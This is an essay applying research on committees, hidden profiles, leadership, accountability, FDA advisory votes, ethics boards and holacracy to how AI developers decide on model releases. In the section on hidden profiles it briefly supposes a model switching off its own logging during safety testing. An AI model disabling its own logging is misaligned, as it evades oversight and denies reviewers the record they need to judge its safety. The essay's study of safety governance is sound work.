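Committees in London also changed interest rates less than individuals did. Lombardelli and colleagues worked out a near-optimal rule for the game, and 92% of individuals moved rates around more than this rule would have, compared with 9% of committees. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which covers 33 articles, found mixed results but an overall tendency for groups to shift towards risk, so the London result does not show that groups are cautious by nature. One explanation for such shifts is that members mostly think of arguments for whatever the majority already favours, so discussion pushes the group further in that direction. If so, a board whose members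 already expect to launch would become keener to launch after discussing it.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

In the urn and interest-rate games, every member saw all the evidence. Committees exist partly because members know different things, and psychologists have studied this situation with a task called a hidden profile. Each member receives part of the evidence, and each part on its own points to the wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by pooling the parts.

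*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example with three people and eleven facts that is easy to adapt to a release decision. Suppose there are seven reasons to hold a model back and four to release it, all equally strong. All three reviewers know the four reasons to release and one of the reasons to hold. Each also knows two of the other six reasons to hold, which neither of the others knows. Each reviewer therefore sees four reasons to release and three to hold, and without discussion all three would vote to release. If they tell each other everything they know, they will count seven reasons against four and hold the model back.

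Stasser and Titus expected groups to fail at this because people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and because a fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. With eight members, the fact everybody knows comes up 94% of the time, but the fact only one member knows still comes up 30% of the time. Adding people to a meeting therefore does not by itself make a fact that only one of them knows more likely to come up.

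Stasser and Titus had students in groups of four choose the best of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, and each of the others had four. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each member read about only two of the best candidate's good points, though the group as a whole had all eight. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) reports that 83% of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% of the others did. Stasser and Titus also asked members what they remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion, and found that talking tended to preserve members' distorted impressions instead of correcting them.

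Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different parts of the evidence than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of the time on what everybody already knew.

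Most participants in these studies were students, but experienced board members also did poorly on the task. Coffeng and colleagues had 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three, choose a manager from three candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other two each had four good and six bad, but each participant's information sheet made the best candidate look weaker than the others. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, 8 (19%) chose the best candidate, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Before the experiment, eight other board members had seen the complete profiles, and each had chosen the best candidate on their own.

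The groups mostly ratified their first impressions. In 35 of them, at least two members had preferred the same candidate before anyone spoke, and 29 of the 35 chose that candidate. Stasser and Titus had hoped that early disagreement would prompt a fuller exchange, but none of the seven groups whose members started with three different favourites found the best candidate, though seven groups are too few to settle the matter. Participants were nevertheless confident in their decisions and satisfied with how they had reached them.

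Half of the groups also received a procedure intended to improve the discussion. Some had to assign one member to speak for each candidate, and others had to fill in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Groups with a procedure spent longer on the discussion and felt they had weighed the pros and cons better, but three of the 21 chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups without one.

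In some ways, the experiment made sharing information harder than it needs to be on a safety board. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their sheets before handing them in, and nobody told them that their colleagues had read different things. A safety board can keep its documents at hand and ask each member what they know that the others may not. Coffeng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shared more when they could consult their information during the discussion. The candidates' qualities also counted equally, so finding the right answer was a matter of counting. In a safety review, a single fact, such as a model switching off its own logging, may outweigh ten others. A member who holds such a fact might press it harder than a participant would press one of ten traits of an imaginary manager, but only if she knows how important it is.

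It also isn't clear whether strangers are worse or better than colleagues at sharing information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the evidence, whereas groups that included people who knew each other did best when members held separate clues. Familiar groups pooled their information, while strangers tended to just add up their opinions. But Coffeng and colleagues mention research in which familiar groups shared less.

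In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups talked more about information all three members had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information that one member alone had.

The hidden-profile experiments, which are sometimes cited against committees as such, compare groups whose members know everything with groups whose members know different parts. One person who knew only one part would usually do no better. An executive who hears from three advisers in turn can make the same mistake if all three lead with the facts they have in common. The results from the eight board members with complete profiles suggest giving all the evidence to whoever decides. That was easy with 30 short descriptions, but with two hundred pages of test results, nobody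 knows beforehand which page will matter, which is the problem Jensen and Meckling describe.

### What a leader adds and what a leader suppresses

Most real committees have a chair, and Blinder and Morgan's Berkeley experiment tested whether a leader helps. In 22 of the 42 groups, the student with the best solo score became leader. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. These students were clearly better at the game, with solo scores nearly 11 points higher than their colleagues'.

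Having a leader made no detectable difference to a group's score. After allowing for members' ability, groups with a leader scored 0.16 points lower than groups without one, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Groups with a leader did not make their first move any sooner, and that move was not correct any more often. The average skill of the members predicted a group's score better than the leader's skill did, so the leader, who was the best player, evidently did not pass much of that skill on to the group.

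Blinder and Morgan caution against making too much of this result. Ties were rare, so leaders seldom used their casting vote. Leaders may also have emerged in the groups that officially had none. The participants were strangers who spent only ninety minutes together, so leaders had no time to earn respect. Everyone had the same goal, whereas a leader may matter most when members want different things. Most importantly, the leaders had only a casting vote and could not overrule anyone, so the experiment is no guide to how well an executive would decide alone after hearing the committee.

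A group may perform worse when its leader has more power. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments on teams with a joint task. Before the task, some leaders did a short exercise that made them feel powerful, such as recalling a time when they had power over others. These leaders talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. These effects did not appear when the person who felt powerful held no formal position as leader. Tost and colleagues' explanation is that people let an official leader dominate a conversation when they would not let a colleague do so.

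Silence from the others is especially harmful in a hidden profile, because the leader cannot supply information that only a quiet member has. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters reminded leaders that every member could contribute to the team's success. That is encouraging, since a reminder is easy to give, but an effect that one sentence can remove may also be fragile. Psychologists have had difficulty reproducing a number of findings that rest on brief exercises of this kind. An executive's power over careers also continues after the meeting, so the experiments probably capture only the part of the problem that comes from the leader's manner.

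The two experiments suggest that a senior person who wants information from a review should speak late, though neither gives grounds for removing the chair. If the executive opens the meeting by saying the logging problem looks like a fault in the test set-up, the tester has to contradict him before she can describe what she saw.

### Responsibility when no single vote decides

In the experiments described so far, a wrong answer cost the players a few dollars and hurt nobody else. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) instead let participants take a sum of money and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and let the mouse live. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member agreed to the killing, all eight mice died. A significantly larger share of people agreed to the killing in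 groups than alone.

In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Someone who thinks each of the others has a 30% chance of taking the money has only an 8% chance of saving the mice by refusing, and gives up the money for certain. Falk and colleagues asked participants how likely they thought their own choice was to be decisive, and these beliefs explained much of the difference. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where participants chose between money for themselves and a donation to charity, and the effect grew when people played again.

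Whether this applies to a safety board depends on its voting rule. The mice died if any one person agreed, which corresponds to a company in which any one of eight reviewers can release a model. Few companies would choose that rule, but under majority rule it is nearly as tempting to think that one's own vote won't matter. On a board of five whose other members each approve with a probability of 90%, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens about 5% of the time. If release needs everyone's approval, her refusal changes the outcome whenever the other four approve, which happens about 66% of the time. If she is the only signer, her refusal always changes the outcome.

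The experiment is therefore an argument against boards on which a reluctant member can tell herself that the model will be released anyway, but a much weaker one against boards whose members each have a veto. No one has tested this prediction on release decisions, and reviewers may not work out how likely their vote is to change the outcome. Most reviewers also aren't paid directly for approving a release, though a bonus that depends on the launch would be similar.

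When several people must sign, they can become careless, which psychologists call social loafing, and a veto does not prevent this. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, loafing tends to occur where members share the responsibility for failure and nobody can single one of them out, as in a tug of war. This differs from the problem in the mouse experiment, where participants knew exactly what they were agreeing to, because a loafing reviewer never finds out. Separate assignments would help, because if only one member has to read the raw logs, everyone will know who missed something in them.

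### When having to explain a decision improves it

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments on whether people judge more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and found that it depends on the kind of accountability. Typically the experimenter tells some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to someone, and compares them with participants who expect no questions. The first group sometimes shows less bias than the second, sometimes the same amount, and sometimes more.

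According to the review, people think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy and wants to know how they reached their judgement. Each condition removes an easier option, such as agreeing with what the boss wants to hear or defending a decision already made.

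An executive who signs for a release may meet few of these conditions. He may have announced the launch date months ago, know that the board hopes for a launch, and expect to answer questions only after an accident, if at all. Telling him that he is personally accountable could then lead him to build a better case for what he was going to do anyway. A reviewer comes much closer to meeting the conditions if she knows from the start that an outside expert, whose views she doesn't know, will examine her reasoning. This is true whether she sits on a committee or decides alone.

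Lerner and Tetlock's last condition rests on a distinction between process accountability, where people answer for how they decided, and outcome accountability, where they answer for how things turned out. Outcome accountability works poorly when disasters are rare. If one model in twenty is unsafe, an executive who signs ten releases without reviewing them has a 60% chance of releasing no unsafe models, and will then look better than a careful executive who held back two safe ones. Judging both by results therefore rewards the careless executive more often than not. The results also become clear only after the harm has happened.

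Asking about process has the opposite weakness, because people can follow the right steps and learn nothing. The Dutch board members who received a discussion procedure could have told an auditor that they had used one, yet 18 of their 21 groups chose the wrong candidate. An auditor would learn more by asking which facts only one member had known before the meeting and whether anyone had mentioned them.

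## What statistics show about teams and standing review bodies

Researchers can seldom decide who leads a working team or how a government agency reviews drugs, so they have to compare existing arrangements. A team that shares its leadership may differ from other teams in many other ways, and it may share leadership because it is already successful.

### Shared leadership

*A meta-analysis of shared leadership and team effectiveness* (Wang, Waldman and Zhang, 2014) pooled 42 samples of teams and found a correlation of 0.34 between how widely a team shares leadership and how effective it is. If both measures follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for shared leadership has a 61% chance of being in the top half for effectiveness, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

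Effectiveness here includes members' attitudes to their team, and the correlation with performance alone was weaker. The correlation with effectiveness also depended on what members shared. When they shared traditional leadership (organising the work and looking after colleagues), it was only 0.18, which lowers the 61% to 56%.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations*, D'Innocenzo, Mathieu and Kukenberger (2016) looked only at performance. Using 50 results from 3,198 teams, they also found a positive relationship between shared leadership and performance. But the relationship was weaker for complex tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues had found it stronger. Judging whether a model is dangerous is complex, so the two analyses have conflicting implications for a safety board.

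Researchers often measure shared leadership by asking members how far they share it. If the same members also rate the team's performance, those who enjoy being on the team will tend to give high marks for both. If this general good feeling accounts for a quarter of the variation in each rating, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.25 even when leadership and performance are otherwise unrelated. With the same amount of good feeling, an observed correlation of 0.34 would correspond to an underlying one of 0.12. Measuring performance by sales figures or a customer's verdict would largely avoid the problem.

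One result counts against good feeling as the whole explanation. Some researchers ask each member which colleagues they look to for leadership, then count the links. A team of five has 20 possible links, so if members name 15 of them, the network has a density of 0.75. D'Innocenzo and colleagues found stronger relationships with network measures than with members' overall ratings. Good feeling should affect an overall rating more easily than a list of names, so if it were responsible, the overall ratings should have shown the stronger relationships. Both methods still depend on members' answers.

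Neither method shows whether shared leadership or good performance came first. A manager may leave a successful team to run itself and supervise a failing one closely, so that performance affects leadership. A third meta-analysis, *The shared leadership of teams*, attributes part of the relationship to team confidence. The theory is that sharing leadership makes teams confident and confidence improves their work, but success also makes teams confident.

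The same meta-analysis found that shared leadership helps predict performance even after allowing for leadership by the appointed leader. A team can evidently have both kinds of leadership, so these studies give no reason to take the decision away from the executive who signs.

### Hierarchy inside teams

*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) reports on 54 studies with 13,914 teams. It found a correlation of −0.08 between hierarchy and performance, and of −0.11 between hierarchy and viability, a team's capacity to go on working together. On the bell-curve assumption, a team in the top half for hierarchy has a 47% chance of being in the top half for performance. This disadvantage is very small, so it is an exaggeration to cite the study as proof that hierarchy ruins teams.

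An average close to zero can hide larger effects that cancel out. Greer and colleagues expected hierarchy to help teams by improving coordination and to hurt them by causing conflict. They found support for the harm from conflict, but not for the benefit from coordination. Hierarchy did more damage where members had different skills and where their ranks could change. It was more useful where the task was ambiguous. Neither the complexity of the task nor how much members depended on each other made a detectable difference. (The original article also listed unstable membership among the conditions that make hierarchy worse. Greer and colleagues withdrew that result after correcting how they had classified one study.)

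In a release review, testers, lawyers and product managers have very different skills, which should make hierarchy more harmful. But they also have to interpret ambiguous results, such as 3 bad runs out of 40, which should make hierarchy more useful. The study provides no way to estimate the net effect.

Some of the studies of hierarchy measured how steep the differences in members' power or status were, and others measured how far power was concentrated at the centre. Neither is the same as a rule that one person signs. A committee of five with equal votes and one feared vice president would count as steeply hierarchical, while a group whose executive signs alone, after a frank discussion among people who treat each other as equals, might not. Reverse causation is possible here too, since a team that is doing badly may start to fight over rank, or its managers may impose a stricter chain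 of command.

### Hierarchical cultures in the Himalayas

Average performance is a poor guide to rare disasters. Himalayan mountaineering is unusual in having long records of both success and death.

Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams*, analysed 5,104 expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. The expeditions took place between 1905 and 2012, according to an interview with Anicich by the German broadcaster DW. The researchers measured hierarchy by how strongly each country's culture endorses hierarchical values. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, and more of their climbers died on the way.

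The measure describes a country's culture, so an expedition from a hierarchical country may still have had an easy-going leader. The countries also differ in wealth, equipment and the prestige of reaching a summit, any of which might affect both results. Anicich and colleagues controlled for environmental conditions, attitudes to risk and several features of the expeditions and countries. They also found the pattern only in groups, not among people who climbed alone. That is their best evidence, because solo climbers have the same national habits and equipment but nobody to command or obey.

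Their explanation is that hierarchy helps a group coordinate but discourages junior members from speaking up. They also surveyed expert climbers from 27 countries, who expected both effects. But nobody recorded what the climbers on those 5,104 expeditions said to each other. Some of the deaths may also have a simpler explanation, because if more members of a group climb high, more of them are exposed to the most dangerous part of the mountain, whether or not anybody kept quiet.

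Neighbouring countries also share history and culture, so 56 countries do not amount to 56 independent pieces of evidence. *Reply to: Controlling for non-independence of nations should not be the default choice in cross-cultural research* reports that most comparisons of countries do not try to account for this, and that doing so can appreciably change the results. *Non-Independence of Nations* warns against applying one standard remedy to every study. The Himalayan result may well hold after such a correction, but the thousands of climbers make it look more certain than it is.

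If the result applies to companies, a developer with a strong chain of command would complete more launches but also have more accidents. The researchers do not recommend removing the leader. In INSEAD's *The power of hierarchy in high-pressure situations*, Galinsky gives the example of surgery, where the surgeon needs to be in charge but hospitals put nurses in charge of the checklist. A developer could similarly let the tester control the list of checks that must be complete before the executive signs. This advice is drawn from the study, but the expedition records cannot show whether it works.

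### Advisory votes at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug or medical device. For some decisions, it first convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, along with representatives of patients, the community and industry. The committee discusses the evidence, almost always in public, and usually votes. The agency then decides, and it may disregard the vote. An AI developer would have the same arrangement if a board advised its chief executive on each release and published the result.

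*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined all 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three quarters of these, it was more restrictive than the committee, for example by not approving a drug the committee had supported.

The FDA looks more cautious than its committees when they disagree about approving new drugs, but less cautious when they disagree about safety measures. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes Zhang on 27 meetings about actions such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. The FDA departed from the recommendation in 13 of them, and in 12 of the 13 it was less restrictive, because it had not taken the recommended action within a year. In both kinds of disagreement,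 the agency left things as they were, by not approving the new drug or not adding the new warning. Whether inaction looks cautious or lax depends on the default, as it does with a deadlocked board.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, followed decisions for longer. They covered 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the votes. For new drugs, the results depended on when they looked:

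| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After a year, the FDA was the more restrictive party in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%, almost exactly the share that Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 it was the less restrictive party in 20 of 25, because most of the apparent refusals had turned out to be delays. Approvals after a negative vote also mostly came late, a median of 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. New evidence may have appeared in the meantime, so many of these approvals may not have overruled the committee. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to look again. In six cases where it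 did, the committee reversed its negative vote and the FDA approved the drug.

The 88% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because committees favoured most new drugs and the FDA eventually approved most of them. If the agency had approved the same number of drugs at random, it would have matched the committees' votes about 62% of the time.

The rest of the agreement does not necessarily mean that the committees persuaded anyone. Daval and colleagues mention that the advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the FDA may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA has some means of arranging committees, since half the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The temporary members' recommendations matched the agency's decisions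 slightly more often than the permanent members' did (87.5% against 80.7%), but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The FDA also decides which drugs go to a committee. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They cite earlier research in which the share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the decline as a sign that the agency uses committees strategically. Committee meetings take considerable resources to prepare for, so the decline may have a more innocent explanation. Either way, a high rate of agreement between the FDA and its committees covers only the drugs that the committees reviewed. A developer could likewise follow its safety board's advice every time and still avoid scrutiny by sending the board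 only the easy cases.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from a committee's advice more often when the committee was divided. Members' conflicts of interest, speeches by the public and media coverage made no detectable difference. It seems reasonable for an agency to give less weight to a split vote. But members who know it does so and want their advice followed have a reason to hide their doubts and vote together, much as the experts do in Visser and Swank's model of reputation.

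These studies measure whether the agency and its advisers agreed. They do not show who was right when the two disagreed, or how many approvals or refusals were wrong.

### The aducanumab approval

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, was the first new treatment for Alzheimer's disease since 2003. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019, after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. When the company and the FDA later looked at the data again, Study 302 seemed to show a benefit, but Study 301 did not.

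On 6 November 2020, an eleven-member FDA advisory committee considered the drug aducanumab. Ten members voted that Study 302 could not reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reports that five members voted yes on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, six were uncertain and nobody voted no.

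The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 on different grounds from those the committee had rejected. It used accelerated approval, which lets the agency accept an effect on a substitute measure if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The substitute here was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Dunn (2021), then head of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, explained the decision to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* and acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval. Its members never voted on whether less plaque would mean slower decline, the question that decided the approval.

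An adviser's influence depends on who writes the questions it is asked. If a safety board votes that a model is too risky to publish for download, and the company then offers it to paying customers on the grounds that this is a different proposal, the company has not technically overruled the board. The company may even be right that the proposals differ, but the board should have had a chance to consider the second one.

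The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce spent 18 months investigating the FDA's approval of Aduhelm. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), describes a divided agency. FDA statisticians had doubts about the inconsistent data. The agency considered traditional approval for nine months, until an internal council of experts responded unfavourably on 7 April 2021. It then granted accelerated approval after three weeks of review. The approval covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage.

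Dunn had suggested the formal meeting with Biogen that reopened the matter in 2019. FDA staff and the company then had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and wrote the advisory committee's briefing document together. The FDA's internal review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when its offices disagreed so strongly. Fama and Jensen's advice to separate the people who propose a decision from those who ratify it applies quite directly here. According to Fortune (2022), the FDA replied that frequent contact with companies is part of its job and that the internal review had found its staff's work with Biogen appropriate.

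The committee's outside experts voted almost unanimously against aducanumab even after reading a briefing document that the applicant had helped write, which is a point in favour of using outside experts. Because they voted publicly, the disagreement could not be hidden. RAPS notes that the FDA does not usually explain why it approves a drug after a negative vote, but that it did so for aducanumab. An advisory vote can thus improve accountability without changing the decision, though this advantage mostly disappears at a company that keeps its board's votes private.

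The FDA's approval of aducanumab despite a negative advisory committee vote is famous because it was unusual. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event* reports on a study that found only six such approvals from 2017 through 2022. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit, so the dispute ended without a clear verdict on who was right.

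### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, have a veto over studies that involve people. Under US federal rules, university or hospital officials can stop a study the board has approved, but cannot approve one it has rejected.

When many hospitals take part in the same study, each may need approval from its own review board, so the boards' decisions can be compared directly. *Impact of Variation in Institutional Review Board Practice on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports on one observational study submitted for review at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two of these boards picked at random would have treated the study the same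 way about 56% of the time. The researchers' staff spent some 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals, and the slowest approval took more than two years.

*Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study* (McWilliams et al., 2003) found similar disagreement among 31 boards that reviewed a cystic fibrosis study. The boards rated its risk from minimal to high.

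Every board saw the same plan, so differences between studies cannot explain these results. Local circumstances might explain a few of them, since a clinic with especially vulnerable patients could have good reason to be strict. But the same observational study is unlikely to have been harmless in one clinic and intolerable in another, so the verdicts probably depended a great deal on who sat on each board. A company with a single safety board would never notice this problem, because it has no second verdict for comparison.

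The delays are harder to interpret. Some of the delay is time researchers spend filling in forms or answering the board's questions. Researchers who have had bad experiences with ethics boards are also more likely to write an article about it. And these studies measure only the drawbacks of review. If a board stops a dangerous experiment, nobody can count the people it would have hurt. The evidence supports the claim that local boards are slow and inconsistent, but it cannot show that research would be better off without them.

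### Change approval boards in software

Many companies require a change approval board, or a senior manager outside the team, to approve changes to software that customers are using. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now part of Google, has surveyed software professionals about this practice for years. Its founders, Forsgren, Humble and Kim, summarised the early results in *Accelerate* (2018).

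Teams that needed outside approval took longer to put a finished change into use, released changes less often and were slower to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed no less often than other teams'. Teams whose members checked each other's work, or that had no approval process, performed better. Where companies required outside approval only for high-risk changes, the requirement did not correlate with performance. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with a heavyweight approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

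Forsgren, Humble and Kim conclude that outside approval is worse than no approval process, which is more than a survey can show. The same people reported both how their company approved changes and how well its software worked, so a frustrated engineer could rate both poorly. Companies may also set up approval boards because their systems keep breaking. If those companies then have no more failures than others, the boards might be helping. It is easy to believe that outside approval slows delivery, even without the survey, because waiting for a meeting takes time.

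Approval boards may catch few faults in ordinary software because a manager who sees dozens of small changes a week, in code she didn't write, can do little more than check that the form is complete, while a colleague who knows the code can read it. Slow approval may even cause failures, because teams that wait a month for permission bundle many changes together, and a large bundle is harder to test and repair. Both arguments depend on how much the reviewer knows and how often she has to decide, and they could apply to a safety board that reads only summaries.

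The case for releasing without outside approval also depends on being able to undo mistakes. If a faulty change to a website can be reversed in ten minutes, it may be better to release quickly and repair the damage than to look for every fault beforehand. A developer that publishes a model for download cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so time to restore service, one of DORA's main measures of performance, does not apply.

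A failure rate also counts every failure equally. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 50 of them fail. If a board prevented the single worst failure, the rate would fall from 5.0% to 4.9%, and no survey would detect the difference. Yet that one failure might have done more harm than the other 49 combined. The finding that approval boards don't reduce the failure rate is therefore weak evidence about whether they prevent rare disasters, which are the main reason to have a safety board.

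Teams also differ in how much delay they can tolerate. A week's wait is intolerable for a team that releases several changes a day, but a developer that launches a few large models a year can plan for it. The same developer makes many small changes after launch, such as adjusting a filter or rewording the model's standing instructions, and can usually reverse them within hours. For those changes, DORA's results support matching the review to how easily the company can undo the change, rather than sending everything to a board. But even a reversible change can do permanent harm before anybody notices, because a company that switches off a faulty filter cannot recall the answers its users have already received.

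## What happened in organisations that share authority widely

Some organisations that gave their staff a large share in decisions became slow to decide and had nobody accountable for the result, which are critics' usual complaints about participatory governance. Others did well for years. Much of the evidence cited on either side is participants' recollections, which are weaker evidence than a count of resignations or a comparison of similar firms.

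### Groups without formal leaders

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) contains the best-known version of the complaint about accountability. Freeman was an activist in the American women's liberation movement, where many groups refused on principle to have leaders or formal rules. She argues that these groups still had leaders, whom nobody had chosen.

Freeman's explanation starts with friendship. Some members of a group know each other well, talk between meetings and consult each other before decisions. At meetings they listen closely to one another, interrupt each other less and repeat each other's points. The other members learn whose approval they need before proposing anything. Nobody has to plan this, and the friends may not realise that they run the group. But the group cannot take away their power because it never gave it to them. Freeman expects most such elites to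 try to act responsibly, if only to keep their influence, but the group cannot force them to do so.

The movement had the same problem with its public image. It appointed no spokeswomen, so journalists chose them, and the movement could not remove women it had never appointed. Members with full-time jobs had little say because they lacked the time to make friends with influential members. At an AI developer, a few early employees who have lunch together could similarly decide on a launch among themselves, and a newly hired tester would learn of the decision only at the meeting.

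Freeman thinks a group without formal structure can work if its task is narrow, its members are few and similar, they talk constantly, and more than one of them can do each job. A safety review fails to meet at least the last condition, because sometimes only one person can interpret a particular result.

Her remedies leave the group in charge but make its structure explicit. The group gives specific tasks, and the authority they require, to named people who answer to it. It spreads authority among as many members as is reasonable and chooses people for their ability and interest rather than their popularity. It rotates jobs so that nobody treats one as their property, but slowly enough for people to learn them. It shares information with everyone as often as possible. Members also get equal access to the resources the group needs, because a member whose husband owns the only printing press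 has undue influence over its use. In a safety review, those resources include the raw test logs and the computers for running more tests.

Freeman wrote from experience, and she does not count the groups that failed or compare them with groups that had rules. Her account is therefore better evidence of how an unaccountable elite can form than of how often one does harm. In her reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), Cathy Levine called Freeman's essay destructive and distorted, and defended small leaderless groups as a deliberate strategy.

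Something similar seems to have happened at Valve, a successful computer game company that has no managers. Lee and Edmondson (2017), in *Self-managing organizations*, quote its staff handbook, under which employees can approve projects and release products themselves. Taken literally, this is like letting any one of three reviewers release a model. In practice, a game needs enough colleagues who want to work on it, and former employees say that informal status matters a great deal in recruiting them. One compared the company to high school, with popular kids who had acquired power. Former employees may have grievances, and an informal elite may pick good games. The need to recruit colleagues is also a check on bad projects, but a finished AI model has no such check because a few people could put it online.

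### How holacracy works

The promoters of holacracy share Freeman's view of informal power. Integral Leadership Review's *Holding the Question*, an early article about the system, warns that a company without an explicit power structure will develop an implicit one. To prevent this, companies that use holacracy write down who may decide what, in much more detail than most others do.

Holacracy replaces jobs with roles. A role has a purpose, a list of ongoing duties and sometimes a domain, which is something only that role controls, such as a website. One person can fill several roles. Roles that serve a common purpose form a circle, and a role with too much work for one person can become a circle with roles of its own. Under version 5.0 of HolacracyOne's *Holacracy Constitution*, a circle's lead assigns people to roles and sets priorities but does not direct how people carry out their roles.

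Suppose our tester sees the raw logs only after a launch. Holacracy uses the word "tension" for a gap between how things are and how they could be. She takes this tension to a governance meeting of her circle and proposes a policy that the product role must give her the logs ten days before each launch. The others ask questions and react, and she may amend the proposal. The facilitator then asks for objections, which must pass the four tests described earlier. If the product lead objects that the logs don't exist until a week before launch, the two of them have to find a version that removes his objection and still solves her problem. Once nobody has a valid objection, the policy takes effect. The product lead then has to follow it, however senior he is, until another governance meeting changes it.

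HolacracyOne's *Governance Process* says that this is slower than people are used to, but claims that it always leads to a resolution. Voyles quotes a less confident user, Croke, who says that someone could "filibuster" a meeting by objecting repeatedly. That is one person's account of what could happen, and the tests should make it harder, since the objector would need a new argument each time.

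Holacracy provides better accountability than the groups Freeman described, because anyone can look up which role has a duty and who fills it. But the circle's lead can remove someone from a role at any time unless a policy prevents it. A lead irritated by a tester's written authority could therefore remove her from the role without changing the rights attached to it.

### Zappos and Medium

Zappos, an online shoe retailer owned by Amazon, was by far the largest company to try holacracy. It started with its human resources department in early 2013 and had extended the system to the whole company by 2015. Reingold (2016), in *How a Radical Shift Left Zappos Reeling*, describes what followed. Tony Hsieh, the chief executive, announced that there would effectively be no more people managers from 30 April 2015, and offered generous severance to anyone unwilling to commit to the new system. Of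 about 1,500 employees, 18% took the offer and another 11% left without it. In the next staff survey for Fortune's list of the best employers, scores fell on 48 of 58 questions, and Zappos dropped off the list for the first time in eight years.

These numbers are much better evidence than an anecdote, but they do not isolate the effect of holacracy. Some people must have left for the money. Zappos was also moving its entire shop onto Amazon's software, a project so large that the website barely changed for two years, and it had switched its sales strategy from selling in high volume to seeking customers who pay full price. Meanwhile, Hsieh said operating profits were the highest ever. Reingold thought it impossible to tell whether holacracy had affected the business.

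Two of the worst survey results were on whether management had a clear view of where the company was going and whether managers avoided playing favourites. One employee wrote that favouritism had gained new power under holacracy. This fits Freeman's view that formal rules usually leave the informal structure in place and only give people a way to challenge it.

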